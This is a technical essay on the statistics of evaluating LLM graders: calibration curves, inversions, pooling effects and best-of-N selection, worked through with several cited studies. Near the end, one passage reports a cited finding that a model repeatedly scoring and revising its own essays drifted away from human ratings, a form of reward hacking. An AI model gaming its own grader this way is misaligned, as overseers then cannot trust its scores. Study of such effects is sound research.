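The accuracy observed in a bin is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true accuracies. If a share r of n candidates is correct, the limits of the 95% interval, with z = 1.96, are:

[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar interval, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), has no width when r is zero, which would imply certainty after a single wrong answer. The upper Wilson limit in that case is z²/(n + z²), which is 43% for a bin of 5 candidates, 28% for 10 and 16% for 20. A bin with 0% accuracy, like the one at 0.8 in LeVine and colleagues' diagram for a grader built on the open model Gemma-4-26B, can therefore be strong or weak evidence depending on how many candidates it holds.

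Detecting a smaller drop takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies a and b at the usual 5% significance level (known as 80% power), each bin needs about this many candidates:

7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Distinguishing a bin with 60% accuracy from one with 20% takes about 20 candidates per bin, but distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350. If one of the bins receives only 5% of candidates, getting 350 in that bin requires labelling about 7,000 in total. With only 20 candidates per bin and true accuracies of 60% and 70%, the more accurate bin will show fewer correct candidates than the other about one time in five.

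The accuracies of two bins can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the difference itself has to be tested. For example, if one bin has 60 correct answers out of 100 and another has 74 out of 100, the Wilson intervals overlap (50% to 69% and 65% to 82%), but the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Many apparent inversions occur because a bin contains too few cases. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) plots how often patients had a medical outcome at each value of a risk score. In one lung dataset, patients with a score of zero had the outcome slightly more often than those with a score of one. But the zero bin held far fewer patients than the others, and the difference was within sampling error.

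Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, gives a fuller example. PriorProof is a program that scores how unusual the method of a mathematical proof is, without using a language model as the grader. Given two proofs, it picks the one with the higher score as the more unusual. Somani compared its picks with the majority view of three mathematicians on 76 pairs, then sorted the pairs by the gap between the two scores:

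| Score gap | Agreements | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 12 of 19 | 63.2% | 41.0–80.9% |
| Second | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36.3–76.9% |
| Third | 14 of 19 | 73.7% | 51.2–88.2% |
| Largest | 16 of 19 | 84.2% | 62.4–94.5% |

The curve dips between the first two bins, but only by one pair out of 19. Somani treats the order of the middle bins as unresolved and claims only that agreement tends to be higher at the largest gaps than at the smallest. Even that tendency is uncertain, because the difference between those two bins is 21 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −6 to 48, which includes zero. This is so even though the interval for the largest gaps excludes 50% and the interval for the smallest gaps includes it.

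*"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) reports a much clearer curve, made by binning the scores that ArmoRM, a trained reward model, gave to answers to MATH problems. Accuracy rose with each of the twelve bins, from 0.078 in the lowest to 0.920 in the highest. If the true curve were flat and the bins equally full, the twelve accuracies would fall in increasing order by chance less than once in 400 million tries. An inversion could still exist within a bin.

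ArmoRM's scores were poor probabilities, with a mean squared error of 0.4683, whereas giving every answer a score of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.25. Van der Laan and van der Laan used 100 labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities, and the error on the remaining answers fell to 0.2020. Because the curve always rises, it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the large error came mostly from their scale.

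### Candidates from the same task

The Wilson interval and the sample-size formula assume independent candidates. Several attempts at one task often share a mistake, so they carry less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Somani's mathematicians saw 100 pairs of proofs, but 12 pairs appeared three times each to check consistency. Somani merged the repeats before counting, because treating them as separate observations would have made the results look too precise.

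Under a standard formula for clustered data, a bin of n candidates, with m from each task, is equivalent to about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent candidates, where ρ is the correlation in correctness between candidates for the same task. Suppose 20 candidates come from four tasks, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. They are equivalent to fewer than seven independent candidates. If none of the 20 is correct, the upper limit on the bin's accuracy is about 37%, compared with 16% if all 20 were independent.

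The usual solution is to resample whole tasks. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues resampled students in the same way, drawing them at random with replacement, keeping each student's answers together and recalculating their results 1,000 times. The equivalent for a grader is to draw tasks at random with replacement, keep every candidate for each task and recompute the binned curve each time. The middle 95% of the recomputed changes in accuracy between two neighbouring bins gives an interval for that change.

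Resampling fails for a bin with no correct candidates because every new sample also has none, so the interval has zero width. A cautious alternative is to use the number of tasks in the Wilson formula instead of the number of candidates. With four tasks, the upper limit is 49%.

### Isotonic regression as a check

Isotonic regression finds the curve that best fits the labels without ever falling as the score rises. Comparing its fit with that of the raw bins shows how much the fit worsens when inversions are ruled out. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm computes this curve. It finds a bin that is less accurate than the one below it, merges the two, and gives both their combined accuracy. If the merged bin is less accurate than the bin below it, PAV merges those too. It stops when no drops remain.

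For the crossed grader, the algorithm merges the bins at 0.6 and 0.8, which have 8 and 6 correct candidates out of 10 each. The curve changes from 20%, 40%, 80%, 60%, 100% to 20%, 40%, 70%, 70%, 100%. Using the raw bin accuracies as predictions gives a mean squared error of 0.160, and using the isotonic curve gives 0.164.

The raw bins always fit at least as well because they can fit noise. To judge whether the extra 0.004 could be due to chance, an analyst can generate random labels from the isotonic curve, refit both versions and see how often the gap is at least as large. The result here depends largely on the two merged bins. If both have a true accuracy of 70%, the higher bin will have at least two fewer correct candidates than the lower one 23% of the time, so this sample is weak evidence of an inversion. With 100 candidates per bin and the same observed accuracies, a drop that large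 would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. In Somani's data, the algorithm merges the first two bins, which together have 23 agreements out of 38, and this changes each bin's estimate by less than three percentage points.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to draw the CORP reliability diagram, which plots the isotonic curve against the original scores. Each flat stretch of the curve acts as a bin, so the data determine the number and position of the bins. This removes the arbitrary choice that made the rain diagrams unstable. The method also provides uncertainty bands, but these assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable (their order carries no information).

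But the CORP diagram cannot show an inversion. Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and note that practitioners routinely dismiss falling estimates as artefacts. The assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts, but for an LLM grader it rules out the very inversion we want to detect. A real inversion would appear as a flat stretch, just like a range in which the scores carry no information. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of calibration methods, likewise warns that isotonic regression gives sub-optimal results when the true curve is not monotone. Plotting the raw bins on top of the CORP curve shows which flat stretches contain a drop.

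The same comparison works on the ROC curve. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression replaces the original ROC curve with its hull, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. For the crossed grader, this raises the AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.82. This increase is the area between the two curves, and it is small even though accuracy drops by 20 percentage points at the inversion.

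### Formal tests of monotonicity

Testing every pair of neighbouring bins separately makes false alarms more likely. Ten bins give nine comparisons, and if these were independent and the true curve were flat, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 37%. Older tests of monotonicity avoid this by testing the whole curve at once, but a rejection does not show where the curve falls.

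Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, test for a drop between each pair of neighbouring points on a curve while limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5%. They divide each estimated drop by its standard error, simulate how large the biggest of these ratios would be if the true curve were flat, and report a drop only if its ratio exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated values. Reversing the test detects rises, so each step is either shown to fall, shown to rise or left unresolved.

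The paper illustrates the method with data on education and income for 29,501 people. Average log weekly income falls from 6.31 among people with 10 years of education to 6.25 among those with 11. This drop has a ratio of 1.66, below the critical value of 2.40, so the test does not confirm it. The reversed test confirms rises from 11 to 12 years, from 12 to 13 and from 14 to 16. For the peaked grader, the drop between 0.6 and 0.8 has a ratio of 5.2, above the critical value of about 2.1 for three comparisons, so it counts as a demonstrated inversion. The crossed grader's drop has a ratio of 1.0 and remains unresolved.

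The method relies on a normal approximation, which breaks down in small bins, especially those with no correct candidates. Suppose 3 of 5 candidates are correct in one bin and 0 of 5 in the next higher bin. The difference in accuracy is 2.7 times its estimated standard error, which looks significant, but the bin with no correct candidates adds nothing to that estimate. If the three correct candidates were spread at random over the ten, all three would land in the lower bin one time in 12. An exact test based on this kind of count is safer for such bins.

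Tests of neighbouring bins can also miss a slow decline. If accuracy falls from 70% to 61% in three equal steps, each step is three percentage points and may be too small to detect on its own. Wider bins make the decline easier to find, and the isotonic check also detects it because the algorithm merges all four bins.

A curve measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) criticizes earlier guarantees for LLM judges on this ground, since they assume that agreement with humans rises with the judge's confidence. A developer can guard against this by choosing the bins and locating a suspected inversion on one set of tasks, then testing that drop on new tasks. The second test involves only one comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple testing.

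## Pooled curves and ranking within a single task

A drop in accuracy that reappears on new tasks is a real feature of the score-to-accuracy curve, but it may not affect selection. Best-of-N selection compares candidates for one task, whereas a measured curve usually pools candidates from many tasks, so it also reflects which tasks tend to get higher scores. Pooling can create an inversion even when the grader ranks candidates correctly within every task, and it can hide an inversion that exists within every task.

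### How pooling creates or hides an inversion

The pooled accuracy at a given score is the average of each task's accuracy at that score, weighted by the task's share of the candidates with that score. These shares change from one score to the next, so the pooled curve can rise or fall simply because the mix of tasks changes.

Suppose that a grader tends to give long programs high scores, and that hard tasks lead to longer programs than easy ones. The results might look like this:

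| Score | Easy tasks: candidates | Easy tasks: accuracy | Hard tasks: candidates | Hard tasks: accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 50% | 0 | – | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0 | – | 50 | 10% | 10% |

Within each type of task, candidates with the higher score are correct more often. The pooled curve still falls from 67% correct at a score of 0.6 to 10% at 0.8, because five in six of the candidates scored 0.6 come from easy tasks and all of those scored 0.8 come from hard ones. This drop doesn't matter for selection, because the system never has to choose between a candidate for an easy task and a candidate for a hard one.

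If all tasks of one type are alike and the candidates are independent, best-of-2 selection picks a correct answer 72.5% of the time on easy tasks, compared with 65% for random choice. On hard tasks, it picks a correct answer 9.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random choice.

The opposite can happen when the scores mostly track how easy a task is:

| Score | Easy tasks: candidates | Easy tasks: accuracy | Hard tasks: candidates | Hard tasks: accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
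|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 95% | 900 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 900 | 85% | 100 | 5% | 77% |

The pooled curve rises steeply, but within each type of task, answers with the higher score are ten percentage points less accurate. Best-of-2 selection is right 85.1% of the time on easy tasks, compared with 86% for random choice, and 13.1% of the time on hard tasks, compared with 14%. The loss on hard tasks grows with the number of candidates, and best-of-10 selection is right only 8.5% of the time.

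The next table compares the accuracy the best-of-N formula predicts from each pooled curve with the accuracy selection achieves. Tasks of each type appear in proportion to their candidates.

| | False inversion | Hidden inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.8% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-2, predicted from the pooled curve | 35.2% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-2, actual | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| AUROC, pooled | 0.33 | 0.77 |
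| AUROC within easy tasks | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| AUROC within hard tasks | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Both cases are examples of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data reverses within each group, so the pooled figures show the wrong direction of effect. More data would not help, because the developer would only be measuring the same pooled curve more precisely.

Pooling does not distort the curve if the accuracy at each score is the same on every task. Otherwise, a developer can check a suspected inversion by taking pairs of candidates for the same task, one from the lower bin and one from the higher bin, in which exactly one is correct. If the lower-scored candidate is usually the correct one, the inversion exists within tasks. In the false inversion, all such pairs at 0.6 and 0.8 come from hard tasks, and the higher-scored candidate is always correct. In the hidden inversion, the lower-scored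 candidate is correct in 77% of such pairs. LeVine and colleagues' curve for the Gemma-4-26B grader combines several families of tasks, so it needs the same check.

### Landesberg's study of GPT-5 as a judge

Landesberg measured how far pooled agreement overstates a judge's usefulness for selection. He used four comparable responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. Two responses came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Each response also had a reference quality score between 0 and 1, which served as the truth. Since these reference scores measure degrees of quality, the study doesn't classify answers as right or wrong, and it reports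 correlations instead of a score-to-accuracy curve.

Over all responses, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels was 0.47. Within prompts it was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.30. Selecting responses by score recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. GPT-5 picked the response with the best label 31.6% of the time (its top-1 accuracy), compared with about 25% for random choice from four responses.

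#### The variance split

To separate the two correlations, Landesberg splits each score and each label into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. The average is the same for every response to a prompt, so only the deviations affect which response is selected. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the score deviations and the label deviations. In the hidden-inversion example, the pooled correlation between score and correctness is 0.54, while the within-task correlation is −0.09.

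Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The remaining 26% and 19% came from differences between responses to the same prompt. Little of the pooled correlation therefore bears on selection. The within-prompt part equals the within-prompt correlation times the square root of the product of the two within-prompt shares, or 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement between scores and labels about which prompts got good responses overall. If GPT-5 had been unable to tell responses to the same prompt apart, the pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41.

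Landesberg also proves that a pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%. The within-prompt correlation is more informative, because it equals expected recovery when scores and labels are Gaussian and no scores tie. GPT-5's within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Under these conditions, a response scored one standard deviation above its prompt's average has a label 0.27 standard deviations above average, on average, so picking the highest-scored response is expected to bring 27% of the possible gain. GPT-5's actual recovery was six percentage points lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and departures from the Gaussian model.

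#### Ties

GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. It gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so a random tie-break at least partly determined which response was chosen.

There were so many ties probably because GPT-5 gave most responses to a prompt the same few scores. The small number of distinct scores does not explain the ties by itself. If a judge used 20 scores equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would tie. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, replacing continuous scores with 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Where the scores and labels both differed, the response with the higher score had the better label 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as coin flips reduces this to 55.2%. Ties became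 much rarer when Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly, so some of the missing information is recoverable.

#### Where the reference labels came from

Landesberg took the labels from an earlier data pipeline and does not name their source. They probably came from GPT-5 itself. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a dataset with the same number of Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sets of responses, four comparable and one deliberately bad. The same version of GPT-5 that serves as the judge in the later study gave each of those responses a quality score from 0 to 100, rescaled to 0 to 1. The match is strong but indirect evidence. However, a remark in the later paper implies that the labels are human.

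If the labels did come from GPT-5, the study compares one set of AI scores with another and does not show how often the judge picks a response that people would prefer. The 21% recovery may also be too low. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each response once, at a setting that makes its output vary randomly. This adds noise to the labels, so the response with the best label is partly lucky, and "perfect" selection appears to gain more than it really would. Measuring the judge against that inflated gain lowers its recovery.

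#### Other judges and objective labels

Landesberg repeated the measurement with five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
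| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Pooled correlation exceeded within-prompt correlation for every judge. It ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, whereas within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. In this small sample, pooled correlation was a reasonable guide to the judges' order but not to how good any of them was. If GPT-5 supplied the labels, GPT-5.2's large lead may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5.

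A test on mathematics avoids the doubt about labels because each answer is either correct or incorrect. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%. The gap between the correlations was smaller than in the main study. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, so differences in difficulty could inflate the pooled correlation less.

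The main study also differs from ordinary best-of-N selection, which draws all candidates from one generator. Landesberg tested that case with four responses from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%, a figure that is very uncertain with so few prompts. Selection by score did no worse than random choice in any of these experiments. They show that pooled agreement can greatly overstate the benefit of selection, which is a weaker result than the reversal in the hidden-inversion example.

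Pooled agreement is more useful for comparing whole systems, because errors on individual prompts tend to average out. Landesberg and Narayan ranked the systems that produced their five sets of responses by average score from GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper judge than GPT-5. Even the raw scores put 90.9% of system pairs in the same order as GPT-5's labels did.

### The same score can mean different accuracy on different tasks

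Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured how accuracy at a given score varies with the apparent difficulty of the task. They trained models to assign probabilities to possible answers, then used one with 9 billion parameters to score candidate responses for correctness. For each response, they used the average score of the competing candidates to estimate how easy the task was. Responses scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct 75.6% of the time on the tasks that seemed hardest, 93.4% on those in the middle and 98.3% on those that seemed easiest.

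The measure of easiness comes from the same grader as the scores, so it is only a proxy for a task's actual difficulty. Zhuang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with their explanation but not proof of it. Even so, the 23-point spread within one narrow bin means the bin's pooled accuracy depends heavily on which tasks the candidates come from.

Selection changes this mix. Among individual responses with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% were correct. When the system chose the highest-scored of 32 responses, only 78% of the chosen responses in that range were correct. A top score of 0.85 means none of the other 31 responses scored higher, which is unlikely on an easy task, where many responses get very high scores. The tasks left in this range therefore tend to be hard.

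Zhuang and colleagues prove that this effect occurs when easier tasks tend to produce higher scores and, at any given score, accuracy is at least as high on easier tasks as on harder ones. Each extra candidate multiplies a task's weight at a given winning score by the chance that a candidate for that task scores lower. This chance is smaller for easy tasks, so the responses selected at that score come increasingly from hard tasks, and their accuracy falls or stays the same.

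The hidden-inversion example meets both conditions. Its candidates that score 0.4 are correct 23% of the time, but when 0.4 is the highest score in a pair, the selected candidate is correct only 16% of the time. Both candidates score 0.4 in 81% of pairs from hard tasks but only 1% of pairs from easy tasks.

Accuracy at a fixed score can fall as N grows even if the grader ranks candidates well on every task. The fall concerns calibration rather than ranking, so it is not evidence that selection does worse than random choice. Zhuang and colleagues corrected the estimated probability that the winner is correct by fitting a model to the winning score, the average score in the pool and N. On new datasets, this reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.8–14.6 percentage points to at most 1.2. The average score and N help to estimate this probability, but they cannot help to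 pick a better winner because they are the same for every candidate in a pool.

Iyengar found a smaller distortion from pooling when ranking a coding agent's attempts, 22 at each of 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified. The score was a language model's probability that the proposed change was correct. The AUROC was 0.79 when all attempts were pooled and 0.75 among attempts at the same issue, so most of the ranking ability remained within issues. Part of the pooled AUROC came from separating easy issues from hard ones, since an issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it.

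Even this modest gap affected forecasts. When Iyengar pooled the score distributions over all issues, he overestimated the accuracy of best-of-16 selection by 5.3 percentage points. Allowing the scores for each issue to shift up or down together reduced the error to 2.4 points.

He found a larger error on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a system that accepts or rejects answers instead of ranking them. He predicted how much accuracy would improve if the system took the majority of nine judge verdicts on each answer instead of one verdict. With 64 answers per question, he predicted a gain of 10.0 points from pooled acceptance rates, about twice the real gain of 4.8. When he kept the rates for each question separate, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

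### Measurements that bear on selection

The within-task AUROC, the tie rate and the gain over random choice measure selection directly. All three require several labelled candidates for each task.

The within-task AUROC uses only pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate for the same task. Tasks whose candidates are all correct or all wrong supply no pairs, and selection cannot change the result on those candidates either. If every task has the same number of candidates, combining all the same-task pairs gives an AUROC that determines the average benefit of best-of-2 selection:

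average gain over random choice = average of p(1 − p) over tasks × (2 × within-task AUROC − 1)

Here p is the accuracy on one task. Using the pooled accuracy for p adds another error, because it treats differences between tasks as differences between candidates for the same task. In the hidden-inversion example, the pooled accuracy of 50% gives p(1 − p) = 0.25, while the average of p(1 − p) over tasks is 0.12. The pooled figures, including the pooled AUROC of 0.77, predict a gain of 13.5 percentage points, but the within-task figures give the true result, a loss of 0.9 points. For Iyengar's coding agent, the last factor in the formula is 0.58 with the pooled AUROC and 0.50 with the within-task AUROC, so the pooled AUROC alone would overstate the gain by about 16%.

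A developer should also report the tie rate, because AUROC counts each tied pair as half correct. An AUROC of 0.55 could come from a grader that ties 90% of pairs and orders the rest perfectly, or from one that never ties and orders only 55% of pairs correctly. The first grader might need only finer scores, while the second needs better judgment. Reporting both the share of same-task pairs that tie and the share of tasks with a tie for the top score is useful because the two can differ widely, as they did in Landesberg's study (66.5% and 99%).

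Neither measurement is enough for larger pools, so the gain over random choice has to be measured on pools of the size that the system will use. For each pool, the expected accuracy of selection is the share correct among the candidates with the top score. Subtracting the share correct in the whole pool gives the gain for that task. The overall gain is the average over tasks, with an interval from resampling whole tasks. If the average is negative and its interval excludes zero, this shows that selection by score does worse than random choice, whatever the shape of the curve.

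A within-prompt correlation cannot reliably replace measuring the gain directly. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.17 to recover 25% of the possible gain, yet GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%. In a separate test with labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had a correlation of 0.29 but recovered only 2%.

The candidates also have to resemble those the system will choose from. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and its pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four responses, but it could easily reject the bad one.

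## A measured inversion: the Gemma-4-26B rubric grader

LeVine and colleagues measured an inversion on one set of candidates and used it to help explain why selection failed on another. When the open model Gemma-4-26B chose among five of its own programs by rubric score, the chosen programs were correct no more often than single attempts. When the same model revised its programs until they scored 10 out of 10, its success rate rose from 50% to 85%. The paper attributes this contrast to mid-range scores being in the wrong order and to hard tasks having few correct programs to choose from. Readers can use the paper's figures to check how much each reason explains.

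### The tasks and the results

The tasks come from M3ToolEval, a benchmark introduced in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). Its 82 human-written tasks usually require several calls to several tools, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the known solution. LeVine and colleagues used 48 of them: 17 on trade calculations, 15 on travel planning, 8 on decoding messages and 8 on DNA sequences. The system can do any amount of work beforehand, but it may run only one program per task.

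Many wrong programs run without errors. In one example, the task is to decode a message that someone converted to hexadecimal and then shifted by two letters. GPT-4.1's first draft undid the shift before converting the hexadecimal back to text. Every call was valid, but the program printed garbage. The grader, which reads programs without running them, flagged the wrong order and scored the draft 3. The revised program scored 10 and printed the right answer.

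In these experiments, the same model writes the programs, the rubric and the scores, but the correctness labels come from running the programs.

The table shows the results for Gemma-4-26B. Each has a standard error of about one percentage point.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50% |
| Best-of-5, model's own rating without a rubric | 53% |
| Best-of-5, one fixed rubric for all tasks | 52% |
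| Best-of-5, rubric written for the task | 50% |
| Repair loop, free-form criticism without a rubric | 71% |
| Repair loop, one fixed rubric for all tasks | 73% |
| Repair loop, rubric written for the task | 85% |

### The curve

LeVine and colleagues drew the curve by grouping 580 candidate programs from the repair loop into ten bins. In the 0.6 bin, 60% of the programs were correct, but none of those in the 0.8 bin were. The top bin held 329 programs (57% of the total), and 87% of them were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165 and the AUROC was 0.795.

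They made the same measurements for two OpenAI models, with 240 candidates each. They give two values for each model's ECE, in different parts of the paper.

| Grader | AUROC | ECE | Single attempt | Best-of-5 by task rubric | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.796 | 0.063 or 0.106 | 64% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.764 | 0.090 or 0.115 | 65% | 76% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.795 | 0.165 | 50% | 50% | 85% |

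LeVine and colleagues describe both OpenAI models as well calibrated in every bin. Yet Gemma's AUROC is almost the same as GPT-4.1-mini's and higher than GPT-4.1's, so AUROC does not reveal the inversion. Gemma's ECE is worse, but nearly half of it comes from the top bin, where the scores are too high, rather than the middle of the range.

### How many candidates the inversion rests on

The paper gives no count for the 0.8 bin, but the ECE sets an upper limit. Multiplying the ECE by the number of candidates gives the total gap between scores and accuracy, and each bin contributes its own share:

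- Total gap: 580 × 0.165 = 95.7
- Top bin: 329 × (1.00 − 0.87) = 42.8
- All other bins together: 95.7 − 42.8 = 52.9

Each candidate in the 0.8 bin adds 0.8 to the total, because the bin's accuracy is zero. The bin can therefore hold at most 52.9 / 0.8, or about 66 candidates, 11% of all candidates. Rounding in the published figures could change this limit by one or two. The true number is probably lower, since 66 would require every other bin below the top to be perfectly calibrated.

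Even a small bin could be convincing if its candidates were independent. If 60% of programs scored 0.8 were correct, there would be only a 2.6% chance that four in a row were all wrong. But the 580 candidates come from repeated trials on at most 48 tasks. If Gemma made the same mistake in every trial of a single task and got 0.8 each time, that task could fill a bin of several candidates. The bin's zero accuracy would then reflect that one task rather than how the grader uses the score.

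The paper is also unclear about which scores the bins contain. It defines a separate bin for each whole-number score, but describes the "second-highest bin" as having an accuracy of 0.60 at a score of 0.65, which the grader cannot give. Since 0.65 is the midpoint of a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the "0.6" programs may have scored 6 or 7. This description also skips the 0.8 bin, as if it were empty or too small to count.

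#### First drafts and finished programs

The loop's stopping rule shows what kind of candidates fill the lower bins. A run without a 10 continues until two rounds pass without a better score. The first round always counts as an improvement, so such a run lasts at least three rounds, and any run that ends sooner must have reached a 10. About 97% of Gemma's runs ended within two rounds. The average run took 1.73 rounds, so the 580 candidates came from about 335 runs, 329 of which ended with a 10.

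The top bin therefore consists almost entirely of finished programs, and the 251 candidates below it are mostly first drafts that the grader sent back. About 105 of the 335 first drafts would be for travel planning, where Gemma's single attempts succeed 3% of the time. If the loop's first drafts fail about as often, roughly 100 of the 251 candidates in the lower bins are wrong travel programs.

Pooling could therefore have created the inversion if the programs scored 0.8 were mostly travel programs and those scored 0.6 came mostly from easier tasks. A breakdown of the two bins by task would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't include one.

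#### Why correct programs might score 6 or 7

LeVine and colleagues do not explain why the grader got these scores in the wrong order. One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is in their prompts. The rubric instructions require the program to name the arguments in most tool calls and to use the supplied tools for arithmetic where they exist. A program that adds two prices with a plus sign can print the right answer and still fail a critical check, which caps its score at 7.

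The opposite can happen at a score of 8, which the grader is supposed to give when it finds only minor faults. The benchmark requires an exact match, so even a small fault in the output makes the whole answer wrong. If the grader treats such a fault as minor, the incorrect program gets a higher score than a correct one that broke a rule about arithmetic.

### A different source of candidates

LeVine and colleagues also measured the curve on the 2,160 candidate programs used for best-of-5 selection, five for each of 48 tasks in each of nine trials. Gemma wrote these programs independently and without seeing the rubric, whereas in the repair loop the model has the rubric from the first round.

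| | Candidates from the repair loop | Independent candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 580 | 2,160 |
| ECE | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy of the top bin | 87% | 77% |

The grader and its instructions were the same, so the differences come from the candidates. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of the middle bins for the independent candidates, so there is no published evidence that the drop from 60% to zero occurs in the pool the system selected from.

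The top bin's accuracy depends on the share of correct programs in the pool as well as on the grader, so a lower accuracy does not have to mean that the grader became worse at recognising correct programs. If half of the independent candidates were correct, as with single attempts, an accuracy of 77% means that a correct program was about 3.3 times as likely as a wrong one to score 10. With the same ratio, the top bin would be 87% accurate in a pool where two thirds of the programs were correct. The loop's pool could well have been like this, since its AUROC and top-bin counts imply that between 57% and 76% of its programs were correct, depending on how the grader ordered the programs below the top bin.

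A change in the share of correct programs does not by itself explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC compares correct programs with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Some of the fall may reflect the makeup of the loop's pool, which contains both rejected drafts and finished programs. A grader can get a high AUROC on that pool just by telling drafts from finished programs.

The travel tasks show the clearest change. Among independent candidates, only 13 of 135 pools contained a program that scored 10, and the selected program was wrong in all 13. In the repair loop, where nearly every run ends with a 10, 83% of the final travel programs were correct. The 13 pools could come from as few as two tasks, so the true accuracy of such programs may not be zero. Even so, travel programs that scored 10 were clearly less likely to be correct as independent candidates than as products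 of the repair loop. Independent candidates that scored 10 were correct 100% of the time on the DNA tasks and 82% of the time on the trade tasks.

Other studies find that a grader's reliability depends on what it grades. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as graders with 15 models as generators. As the generators became stronger, graders accepted a larger share of both the correct and the wrong answers. Weak generators often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, and stronger ones made fewer of these. A grader's curve measured on one generator's answers may therefore not apply to another's.

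Revising work to satisfy a grader can also make the grader's scores less reliable. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found that when a language model repeatedly scored and revised its own essays, its scores could drift away from the ratings people gave using the same criteria. LeVine and colleagues found that Gemma's top scores were instead more reliable in the revision loop. One likely reason is that their rubrics list specific requirements, such as the order of tool calls, and meeting them often fixes the program. The result may not carry over to tasks with vaguer criteria.

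### Ranking and stopping

LeVine and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing ranking, which needs scores in the right order throughout the range, from stopping at the maximum score, which needs only 10s to be reliable. They add that revision uses the grader's reasons for failing a rubric item, while best-of-5 selection uses only the total score. A note that the output is a string but should be a number is useful for revision whether the total is 5 or 7.

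The condition for ranking is stricter than selection requires, because selection can work well despite an inversion if scores above it usually decide which candidate is kept. For example, if a system drew five of the loop's 580 candidates at random and kept the one with the highest score, 98.5% of pools would include a candidate that scored 10. Based on the curve these candidates produced, the selected program would be right at least 86% of the time, compared with 57% to 76% for random choice.

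Selection would fail only if top scores were rarer and the choice often came down to candidates in the 0.8 bin. LeVine and colleagues write that independent candidates concentrate in the middle bins, but they don't say how many fall in each. Scores of ten are rare on travel tasks, but almost every travel program is wrong, so choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy very little.

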